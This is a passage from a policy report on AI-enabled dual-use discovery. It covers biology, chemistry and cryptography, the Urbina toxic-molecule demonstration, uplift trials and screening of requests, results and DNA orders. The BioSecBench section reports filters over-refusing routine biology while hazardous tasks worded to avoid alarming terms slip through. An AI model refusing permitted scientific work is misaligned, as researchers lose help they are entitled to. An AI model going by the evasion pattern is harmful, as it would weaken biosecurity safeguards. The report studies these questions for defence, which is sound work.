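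The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the best example of transfer between problems. It shows how far one result can spread, but it doesn't show how good a model is at spreading it, because academic researchers made the published transfer to elliptic curves. A list of sensitive problems could miss a connection like this one, since an expert would have named factoring and lattices at once but might not have thought of a 27-year-old hypothesis about logic puzzles. Two companies refuted the hypothesis independently in the same month, which suggests that the refutation did not require a lucky pairing in one very wide search.

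The lattice papers are the hardest to judge because Anthropic has published much less about how it arrived at them. For HAWK and AES, it published the time, the cost and the human role, and for AES it also published some of the prompts and the model's reasoning at the key step. Outsiders would need the same information about the lattice work to tell whether someone directed a model to attack the standards or the algorithm came out of a broader search. The difference matters for safety because a company may not think to consult experts about an attack it wasn't looking for.

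Even the July account lists successes but omits how many ciphers withstood attack, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. CIRG has asked the companies to publish what they tried, which systems were not broken and how much effort they spent on each. The published results are also an incomplete sample. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that US agencies said in December that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use", but the agencies did not name an algorithm.

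## What idea matching has found in biology and chemistry

Biology and chemistry have no public equivalent of the working attack on HAWK. The closest cases are two demonstrations, from 2001 and 2022, in which researchers deliberately used their own search tools to look for weapons. Each search produced a list of candidates, but neither team made or tested any of them.

### A list of viruses

Swanson, the founder of literature-based discovery, published the first demonstration with Smalheiser and Bookstein in 2001. For *Information discovery from complementary literatures*, they compiled a list of viruses that someone might be able to develop as weapons. They chose two bodies of research that were both relevant to the question but had very few articles in common. A computer then searched the records of each and extracted the names of viruses that occurred in both. In the ABC model, this was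 a closed discovery, with the viruses as the B terms.

They justified the list as a guide to the literature, meant to support research that might lead to defences and public health measures. They also said they had stressed methods with wider uses in information science. To test the method, they compared their list with a previously published list of the viruses that military experts considered the greatest threat. Their list included most of those viruses, an overlap very unlikely to be due to chance.

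The overlap is reassuring in one way, because an attacker could already have read the military list. But the search also added viruses that were not on that list. Swanson and colleagues inferred that these viruses share important characteristics with the known threats, which gives health agencies a reason to study them but also makes the list an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The evidence for any single virus is weak, though, since a virus could be listed just because two groups of scientists had both written about it.

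The paper seems to have caused little public argument. Hu, Yoo and colleagues (2005) published a follow-up, *Mining candidate viruses as potential bio-terrorism weapons from biomedical literature*, at a security informatics conference. A 2006 article on Swanson's legacy, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, lists the viruses alongside fish oil and magnesium as links that his method uncovered, and calls this remarkable for someone who was not a physician.

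One reason may be that people worried more about experiments than about literature searches. In 2004, the US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* recommended that experts review several kinds of biological experiment before the work begins. Comparing published abstracts by computer isn't an experiment, so a study like Swanson's would probably not have qualified for review.

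### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The second demonstration was for a conference on research that might create new threats, held every two years by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for drugs, to speak about misuse. The company's software proposes molecules and predicts how they will behave in the body, and it normally avoids toxic ones. For the talk, the company's scientists set it to favor toxic molecules instead.

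Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) report in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the software took less than six hours to produce about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data. Others appeared to be new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known weapons. Fabio Urbina told Scientific American (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*) that the work felt "a little surreal" because it was no different from what the company did every day.

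Urbina and colleagues published the number of molecules but not the list, and did not investigate how to make them. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld a data hazard and released an idea hazard. They acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They evidently thought a warning to the industry was worth the risk. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from King's College London, where Filippa Lentzos worked, calls the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use such software.

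The molecules on the list are predictions that would have to be tested in a laboratory. The software estimates toxicity from measurements of other molecules, so its estimates are least reliable for molecules unlike any that chemists have tested. A molecule on the list may also be impossible to make, or may fall apart too quickly to matter. At one molecule a week, a single chemist would need about 770 years to make and test them all. The chemist would start with the most promising ones, but choosing those would rely on the same predictions that need testing.

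*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to Urbina and colleagues' paper, calls the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and says the world already has enough of them. This is a good point about motives, since someone who wants to poison people has little reason to gamble on an untested molecule when governments have already documented the effects of others. Both objections count against treating the result as 40,000 new weapons. They are weaker against the paper's main claim, that a company could use an ordinary drug-discovery tool to design chemical weapons in an afternoon and that hardly anyone in the industry had thought about it.

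### A new enzyme system

A much bigger search in 2026 had a harmless purpose. Anthropic opened a biology laboratory that spring, and in September *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the lab's first result. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and reduced them to 20 that seemed worth a closer look, each with a report for people to read.

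One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for a previously identified enzyme. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial antiviral defence that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. The agents also identified a partner gene next to the enzyme's gene. Anthropic named the combination ART and found it mainly in viruses that infect bacteria.

Nobody knows what ART does. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's laboratory tests, infected bacteria copied the repeats into short pieces of RNA, which suggests that the repeats have some use. Anthropic has not shown that ART edits genes, or even that the enzyme is active. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". But the biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of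 genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

There is also a dispute about who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. They had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but published nothing. They had regularly used Claude and shared unpublished results with it, and Mestre at first worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anadolu Agency's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on what users typed and that its molecular biologists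 have no access to such records.

Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. According to Recul, he thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic's documents partly support him. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's blog post with its technical report. The blog post limits the scientists' involvement to the first prompt and the laboratory work, but the technical report describes a first phase without human intervention, which ended with the written reports, and a second in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The agents therefore probably deserve credit for spotting the pattern, but less for showing that it was a system.

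Until the Copenhagen team publishes, outsiders cannot compare the two findings. If Anthropic's account is right, this is a case of independent rediscovery, in which a day's search found something that specialists had worked on for years. That would be impressively fast, although the specialists may well know more about it. The search was also fairly narrow. The agents covered an enormous amount of data, but it was all of one kind, and the prompt told them which family of enzymes to look at. They found a pattern that somebody now has to explain through lab experiments, and anyone searching with a harmful purpose would face the same problem.

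### Help for novices

Specialists carried out the two demonstrations and the enzyme search, but most research on AI and biological weapons is about whether a language model could help people with little training. Researchers call this extra help *uplift*, and usually measure it by comparing a group that has a model and the internet with a control group that has only the internet. Uplift for novices would let more people do what trained biologists can already do, but the greater worry with idea matching is uplift for experts, which could lead to something that nobody can do yet.

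Early trials found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024), the research institute RAND had teams of three play attackers, and each member spent up to 80 hours over seven weeks planning an attack. Experts who judged the plans found no statistically significant difference between teams with a language model and teams without one. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published the same month, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

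By 2025 both the models and the results on paper had improved. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's tests, describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those without it. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest of its computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as the control group and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

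Written tests of laboratory skill give similar results. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Specialists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The questions were deliberately hard to look up, so the result suggests that such knowledge is not limited to experienced people.

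The research organisation Active Site then ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In it, 153 novices attempted a series of harmless tasks that together resemble work with viruses. The table compares its results with those of Anthropic's planning trial.

| What people had to do | Internet only | Internet and a language model |
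|---|---:|---:|
| Write a plan (average score, Anthropic) | 25% | 63% |
| Complete the core laboratory tasks (Active Site) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Complete one basic laboratory task (Active Site) | 55% | 69% |

In the laboratory, the model made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The percentages in the second row represent five people out of 76 and four out of 77. These numbers are so small that the trial could easily have missed a real effect; even ten successes against five might have been due to chance. People with the model did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean the model hindered people.

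The written and laboratory results are compatible because a plan earns points for each correct part, while an experiment fails if any essential part fails. Novices may also not know what to ask the models. In the computer-based trial, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

All of these trials are limited by the months they take to run and write up. Active Site's participants worked in the summer of 2025, using models well behind the best of late 2026. The trials are therefore better evidence of what kind of help matters than of how much help people can get today.

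Companies have newer results but publish only part of them, partly because a full account of what a model got right could be hazardous. This makes their warnings hard to check. The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, complains that the company makes strong public claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and fears that this will lead to harsh rules that hold back new treatments. The complaint about evidence is fair, given what outsiders can see, but the published trials are also too small and too old to show that the risk is low.

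### New findings by experts

There is much less evidence about whether AI can help experts create something new and dangerous, and hardly anyone could run a controlled trial to test this. Results from harmless research are the best guide.

In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that AI tools could design fairly simple biological molecules but not a new virus, and that the data to train a tool to do so did not exist. Within six months, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used AI to design complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. A mixture of the designed phages overcame bacteria resistant to the natural phage on which the designs were based, but a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. The work might therefore one day help doctors treat resistant infections.

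The result made part of the Academies' conclusion outdated sooner than most readers would have expected, but not all of it. Phages are among the simplest viruses, and the team started from an existing one. They had trained the models on data that left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Of the roughly 300 designs they tried to build, 16 worked, which is impressive for whole genomes, but about 19 in 20 failed. CAS thinks building viable designs is now a bigger obstacle to a phage treatment than the computing. As genomes get longer, the number of designs a laboratory has to build and test rises much faster than the cost of the modelling.

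More recent evidence also suggests that the models have learned less than their successes imply. Nature's *Mutating every DNA letter of a genome shows surprising effects* (2026) reports that when researchers changed every letter of a virus's DNA, the top AI models failed to predict the effects. A model can evidently write a few working genomes without being able to predict what a given change will do. Drug companies therefore need to run more experiments. The same limitation offers some protection against misuse, because a harmful design would be just as hard to get right on a computer.

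The design of single proteins has advanced further. One common task is to design a *binder*, a small protein that latches onto a target, as many medicines do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that this used to take protein engineers months per target, and usually took computational experts days or weeks even with specialised AI tools. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two of Anthropic's models have designed working binders and beaten human experts on some targets. Without help, the models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design software and screened the candidates. In one version of the experiment, they could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced AI chips within 48 hours, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously.

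pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports the company's statement that a later model speeds up parts of drug design about tenfold and recovers from failures along the way as well as skilled people do. These are the company's own figures for parts of the process, so the time to a finished drug will shrink by much less. But they do blur the line between novices and experts. If a model can run the specialists' software by itself, a person without their training may be able to start a design project that once needed a specialist. The person would still have to know which target was worth choosing, and what to do with the protein afterwards.

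### Skill, materials and testing

History suggests these later steps are difficult. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It spent several years trying to make biological weapons, and nobody is known to have died from them. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway did kill people. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the American and Soviet weapons programmes for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that even states had trouble moving work from one laboratory to another, because written instructions left out much of what experienced staff knew how to do.

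This knowledge is called *tacit* because people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words, which is why someone can follow a bread recipe and still bake a bad loaf. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that experts exaggerate how much of it cannot be written down, and that language models can guide a motivated person through much of it. The virology test supports them, since a model that answers practical questions better than specialists must have learned a lot of supposedly tacit knowledge from text. Active Site's trial is evidence against their view, because nearly all of the novices failed to finish even though they could ask a model for help at any time.

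Some arithmetic shows how both could be right. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each one (these figures are invented). The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a tutor raises the chance at each step to 72%, the overall chance more than doubles, to about 19%. But if one step depends on something the tutor can't provide and has only a 2% chance of success, even perfect help with the other four leaves the overall chance at 2%. The tutor's effect therefore depends less on how good the advice is on average than on whether there is a step where advice makes little difference.

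Obtaining materials could be one such step. A model can't supply equipment or ingredients, and governments restrict access to the most dangerous ones. Many companies that make DNA to order also check their customers' orders. These obstacles matter much less to people who already work in the right kind of laboratory. After letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. Someone in that position would already know the basics, so a new idea might be more useful to them than an explanation.

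Testing is a further obstacle, because biological experiments are expensive, can injure the person doing them and may attract attention. Results in a dish also poorly predict what happens in people, which is why most drugs that look promising in the laboratory never reach patients. States could afford large testing programmes, but a small group would have to guess, and the failed predictions about the virus's DNA suggest that it would not yet guess well even with AI.

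### Whether the barriers are falling

Progress has been fastest in work done on a computer. Planning and design have become much easier since 2024, and novices using an AI model can now outscore unaided experts on some written tests. There is no comparable public evidence that untrained people have become better at laboratory work, but there has been only one sizeable trial, and it used older models, so this is weak evidence that they haven't.

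Self-driving labs could change this. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic lab to carry out. Over six rounds and about 36,000 reactions, the experiments cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared the supplies and handled problems.

This is still far from a laboratory that can turn any idea into a product. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, surveyed new developments in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). The survey still describes the gap between AI's ability to compute and its ability to do physical laboratory work as a significant constraint. It also calls data a critical bottleneck, because scientists mostly collect data to answer their own questions rather than to train models. Better data would help both drug designers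 and people who want to cause harm, and datasets, unlike laboratory skills, can be copied.

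## Screening questions, results and orders

Several people have a chance to stop a dangerous finding before it hurts anyone. A developer chooses what a model learns from, someone gives the model a problem, the model produces a result, someone decides whether to publish it and, in biology, someone has to order materials. Screening is a check at any of these points that can stop the work or send it to a reviewer. Early checks take little effort, because one decision can cover thousands of searches, but the people who make them know the least about what a search will find.

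### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Most specialised biological models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers can't screen what people ask. Some developers instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

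To measure the effect, the team trained new versions of another protein model, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how much each would affect a protein, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. On viral proteins, the largest model outscored the smallest by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when it didn't. On all other proteins, the gains were nearly identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

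Removing the data therefore reduced the larger models' performance on viruses and almost nowhere else. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and on some others the largest model did about as well as before. Someone with the missing data and a modest computing budget could also restore almost all of the lost performance. Removing the data may still discourage casual misuse, but it also makes the models less useful to vaccine designers.

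It also depends on knowing in advance which data are dangerous. A developer can identify data about viruses that infect people, but nobody can remove a link between two harmless papers if no one has noticed the link yet. Removing number theory from a mathematical model to protect ciphers would ruin the model for mathematics.

### Reading the list of problems

A company that plans a problem sweep can first read its list and set aside problems that obviously concern pathogens or ciphers in use. At a minute per problem, one person could read 10,000 problems in about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, so there is hardly any excuse for skipping this step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends stricter measures for AI systems that design biological molecules: approval rules that depend on the level of risk, independent review, and logs that an auditor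 can inspect.

The reader can judge only the questions, however, and would probably have passed the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a harmless puzzle about logic.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's co-scientist, a system of AI agents built on Gemini models, checks both the research goals scientists enter and the hypotheses the agents propose. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. Some agents search the literature and suggest hypotheses, and others criticise them. A language model then judges simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses, which gain or lose rating points as chess players do. The agents combine and revise the highest-rated ones.

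Co-Scientist can find real leads. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used it to look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer. Specialists chose five of its suggestions to test on leukaemia cells, and three of the drugs inhibited them. The system also arrived in two days at the unpublished mechanism mentioned earlier, which explains how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria.

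Before the agents start work, an automated review rejects any goal that it judges unsafe. The system then reviews every hypothesis for safety. It drops the unsafe ones from the tournament, doesn't develop them further and doesn't show them to the user. Another agent monitors the overall direction of the research and can warn the user. The system logs everything it does.

Google's team tested the system with 1,200 adversarial research goals from 40 topics, and it stopped all of them in what the team calls a preliminary analysis. If the system let through one adversarial goal in 400, it would have about a 5% chance of stopping 1,200 in a row, so its failure rate on goals like these is probably below one in 400. Real attackers may come up with goals unlike these.

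The bigger limitation is that the adversarial goals tested only the check on requests, not how often the review of hypotheses would catch a dangerous idea that grew out of a harmless goal. That rate matters more for idea matching.

*Nature* published the work in May 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced that individual researchers would get access. By then, Google had run further internal and external safety tests, including independent ones on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It used the results to develop classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that flag unethical goals and limit unsafe output. The announcement contains no scores, so outsiders can't compare the new version with the old one. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the developers expect a scientist always to be involved, but their involvement helps only if they can recognise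 a dangerous hypothesis.

### Filters that react to words

Screening of requests has done much worse in other tests. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a biological hazard that the wording doesn't reveal. All the tasks went to 16 configurations, each a language model combined with software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

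Most refusals came from a filter that the AI company runs, before the model had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Configurations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the wording rather than the biology. One routine task resembles work on antivenoms, and mentioning a toxin could be enough to block it.

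The filters refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones in these tests partly because of how the tasks were worded. The routine tasks contained many alarming words, while the experts had kept obvious ones out of the hazardous tasks. Most requests to a language model have nothing to do with pathogens, and a filter will rarely block those. But the biologists who most need help with dangerous organisms, such as those developing treatments, have to use the alarming words.

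Screening might improve if models reason about the biology. When the team told the agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. The gain is small, and the filters still blocked so many tasks that the models had few left to judge. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes another biological benchmark, cites evidence from other subjects that training models to reason about requests can reduce wrongful refusals without making the models less safe. It also cites a comparison of 32 language models in which those that blocked more toxic requests tended to reject more harmless ones too.

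Counting refusals can be misleading. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models with scientific agents built on them. Given openly harmful requests, the model GPT-6-Luna refused 46% of the time and gave a harmful answer 2.7% of the time. DrugAgent, built on the same model, refused only 8.7% of the time but gave a harmful answer just 1.3% of the time. The difference in harmful answers is too small to prove that the agent is safer, but refusal rates alone would have made it look far more dangerous.

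In all these tests, the harmful request has something wrong with it, even if the wording hides it. But if an innocent question in number theory has an answer that weakens a cipher, even a better filter would find no hazard in the question. Blocking all number theory would stop the dangerous answer, but it would also stop the daily work of thousands of mathematicians.

### False alarms among a thousand results

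The alternative is to check the search results. Suppose a search yields 1,000 results, ten of them dangerous, and a check catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are illustrative, and considerably better than the biological filters achieve on their hardest tasks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous results | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless results | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
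| All results | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The check raises about 59 flags, of which nine are correct, and it misses one dangerous result. It wrongly flags only one harmless result in 20, but about 85% of the flags are false alarms because there are 99 harmless results for each dangerous one. If only one of the 1,000 results were dangerous, there would still be about 51 flags, and fewer than 2% of them would be correct.

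A better check can reduce false alarms or misses, but these are separate improvements. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless results instead of 5%, reviewers would have about 19 flags to read, nearly half of them right, but it would still miss one dangerous result. If it caught 99% of dangerous results instead of 90%, it would miss only one in 100 of them, but reviewers would still have 59 flags to read.

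A second check on the flagged results would reduce the reviewers' work. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 11 flags would remain, eight of them correct. But the two checks together would miss about two dangerous results instead of one. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since two language models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

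Whether people can cope with 59 flags depends on how long each one takes to check. If each took an hour, one reviewer would finish in a week and a half. But two researchers needed nearly a month to check the improved attack on seven rounds of AES, and 59 results of that difficulty would take them almost five years.

### The case for reviewing results

Even with so many false alarms, reviewing results is the best available check for idea matching. The reviewer has the finding and can ask which ciphers depend on the problem it solves, or what someone could do with the molecule it describes. The user's intentions matter much less, so the review works equally well for a criminal, a curious student and an agent that reached a sensitive subject without being directed to it. The reviewer can also stop one finding without blocking the whole field.

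For this to work, the review has to happen before the user sees the result, as in the co-scientist. It also has to consider earlier steps, because steps that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's work when it forms an idea, plans an experiment and writes the paper. Each check receives the warnings from the previous ones, so an idea that seemed slightly worrying at the start gets a stricter check when the agent wants to test it.

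Few people are qualified to do this review, though, and no company could assemble a panel of experts like CIRG's for every flag. A reviewer without the right expertise may pass a dangerous result or hold up a harmless one for months. And if someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else can review the results.

The review would burden honest researchers. In the example, about 50 harmless results have to wait so that reviewers can find nine dangerous ones. Even a short wait can matter a great deal in a race. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, announced their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day. Researchers would also have to let a company's reviewers read their unpublished ideas. The biologists in Copenhagen had already worried about what Anthropic did with theirs, and they would have more reason to worry if a reviewer worked for a competitor.

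Screening would probably block more legitimate work in cryptography than in most fields. Most biologists never need to make a pathogen more dangerous, but cryptographers find out which ciphers are safe by trying to break them. A filter that refused all requests for help with such attempts would have prevented the attack on HAWK, and the flaw might have been found only after people had started to rely on the scheme. AI laboratories are now adding safeguards on cryptography, but nobody seems to have published figures comparable to those for biology on how much legitimate work they block.

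Reviewers of results could be more selective, releasing an attack on a shortened cipher immediately and holding back a practical attack on a system that people use. But a cryptographer most urgently needs to tell the system's designers about the practical attack, so deleting it would leave users worse off than passing it on.

### Checks before publication

An author, an employer or a journal can still remove dangerous details before a finding becomes public. SciTrace checks the draft paper for details a reader could act on, such as instructions for making a substance or code that exploits a weakness, and flags anything that would enable misuse if the agent published it uncut. Removing such details can reduce a data hazard but not an idea hazard.

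The US government also requires review of research in the life sciences. In a summary quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that the government will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work. A reviewer who follows a study from the beginning should notice more than an editor who sees only the finished paper.

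A policy on the life sciences doesn't cover a proof in number theory, and it works best for experiments planned in advance. Biologists who ask an AI system for every possible link between two literatures may not know that a result is high-risk until they read it, and if there are thousands of results, they may never read it.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

In biology there is one more chance to stop a dangerous finding, because many projects use DNA that a company makes to order. The company can compare the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and find out who the customer is.

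*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed how the technology could be used for harm as well as good. By the mid-2000s, DNA companies had screening software they could use voluntarily. In April 2024, the White House published a framework and told scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that met the framework's standards. A presidential order in May 2025 then required agencies to revise or replace the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

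The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it again applies to people and organisations with federal life sciences funding, but strengthens verification and penalties. Suppliers must send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, through a screening service that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The earlier system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

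The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against a whole institution.

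All this was still mostly a plan in December 2026. The government is phasing the policy in and expects it to take full effect in October 2027. Even then, it won't cover laboratories, companies or individuals that rely on private money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. A future administration could also change the policy, because it is not a law. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market.

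Biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the policy as a start. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who regards verified screening as real progress but doubts NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, though he finds some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only to new synthesizers. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old ones but don't have to.

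Support for making screening mandatory is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for this in June 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA companies' support makes sense, because those that pay for screening today have to compete with firms that don't.

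Screening in one country has limited effect when companies sell the product worldwide. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers, without waiting for a treaty. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group.

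In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and public reports to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

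For new discoveries, the main weakness of screening is that it relies on comparison with known dangers. A supplier can recognise a sequence from a familiar pathogen much more easily than a new harmful design. One possible aid is Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which puts a watermark, a hidden mark of origin, into proteins designed by AI. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that doesn't impair how the proteins work. A watermark could make a supplier more confident about where a design came from, but it can't show that the design is safe, and it helps only if developers of design tools adopt it.

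Materials can also cross borders after they are made. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help in any pandemic, including a natural one that screening could not have prevented.

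## Deciding who learns of a dangerous finding, and when

Anyone who finds a practical attack on a system in use has to tell the system's designers, but may have good reasons to delay telling everyone else. *Staged release* means giving a finding to a few trusted parties first and to others later, only in part, or not at all. The table lists the main choices, starting with the most open.

| What the finder does | Who gets the details | Example |
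|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | Everyone | Anthropic's attack on HAWK |
| Consults reviewers, then publishes | Reviewers first, then everyone | Anthropic's lattice papers |
| Limits the data to vetted users | People who pass a check | Redesigned proteins that DNA screening missed |
| Proves the claim but hides the method | Hardly anyone | Google's quantum circuit |
| Warns people without giving details | The finder and some officials | The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 |
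| Says nothing | The finder and perhaps some officials | An attack IBM knew about in 1974 |

### Publishing in full, or after a review

Publishing the full attack on HAWK was easy to justify because no product used HAWK. NIST also runs its competition so that people can break weak candidates before anyone depends on them.

The lattice papers were a harder case because they concern standards that browsers and messaging services already use. Anthropic shared the results with several members of CIRG on November 16, 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026) reports that it also gave them to the US government before publication. Anthropic published the papers on November 30, and CIRG's assessment is dated the same day. People who heard about the new attack could therefore also read outside experts' judgment that it was far too slow to use.

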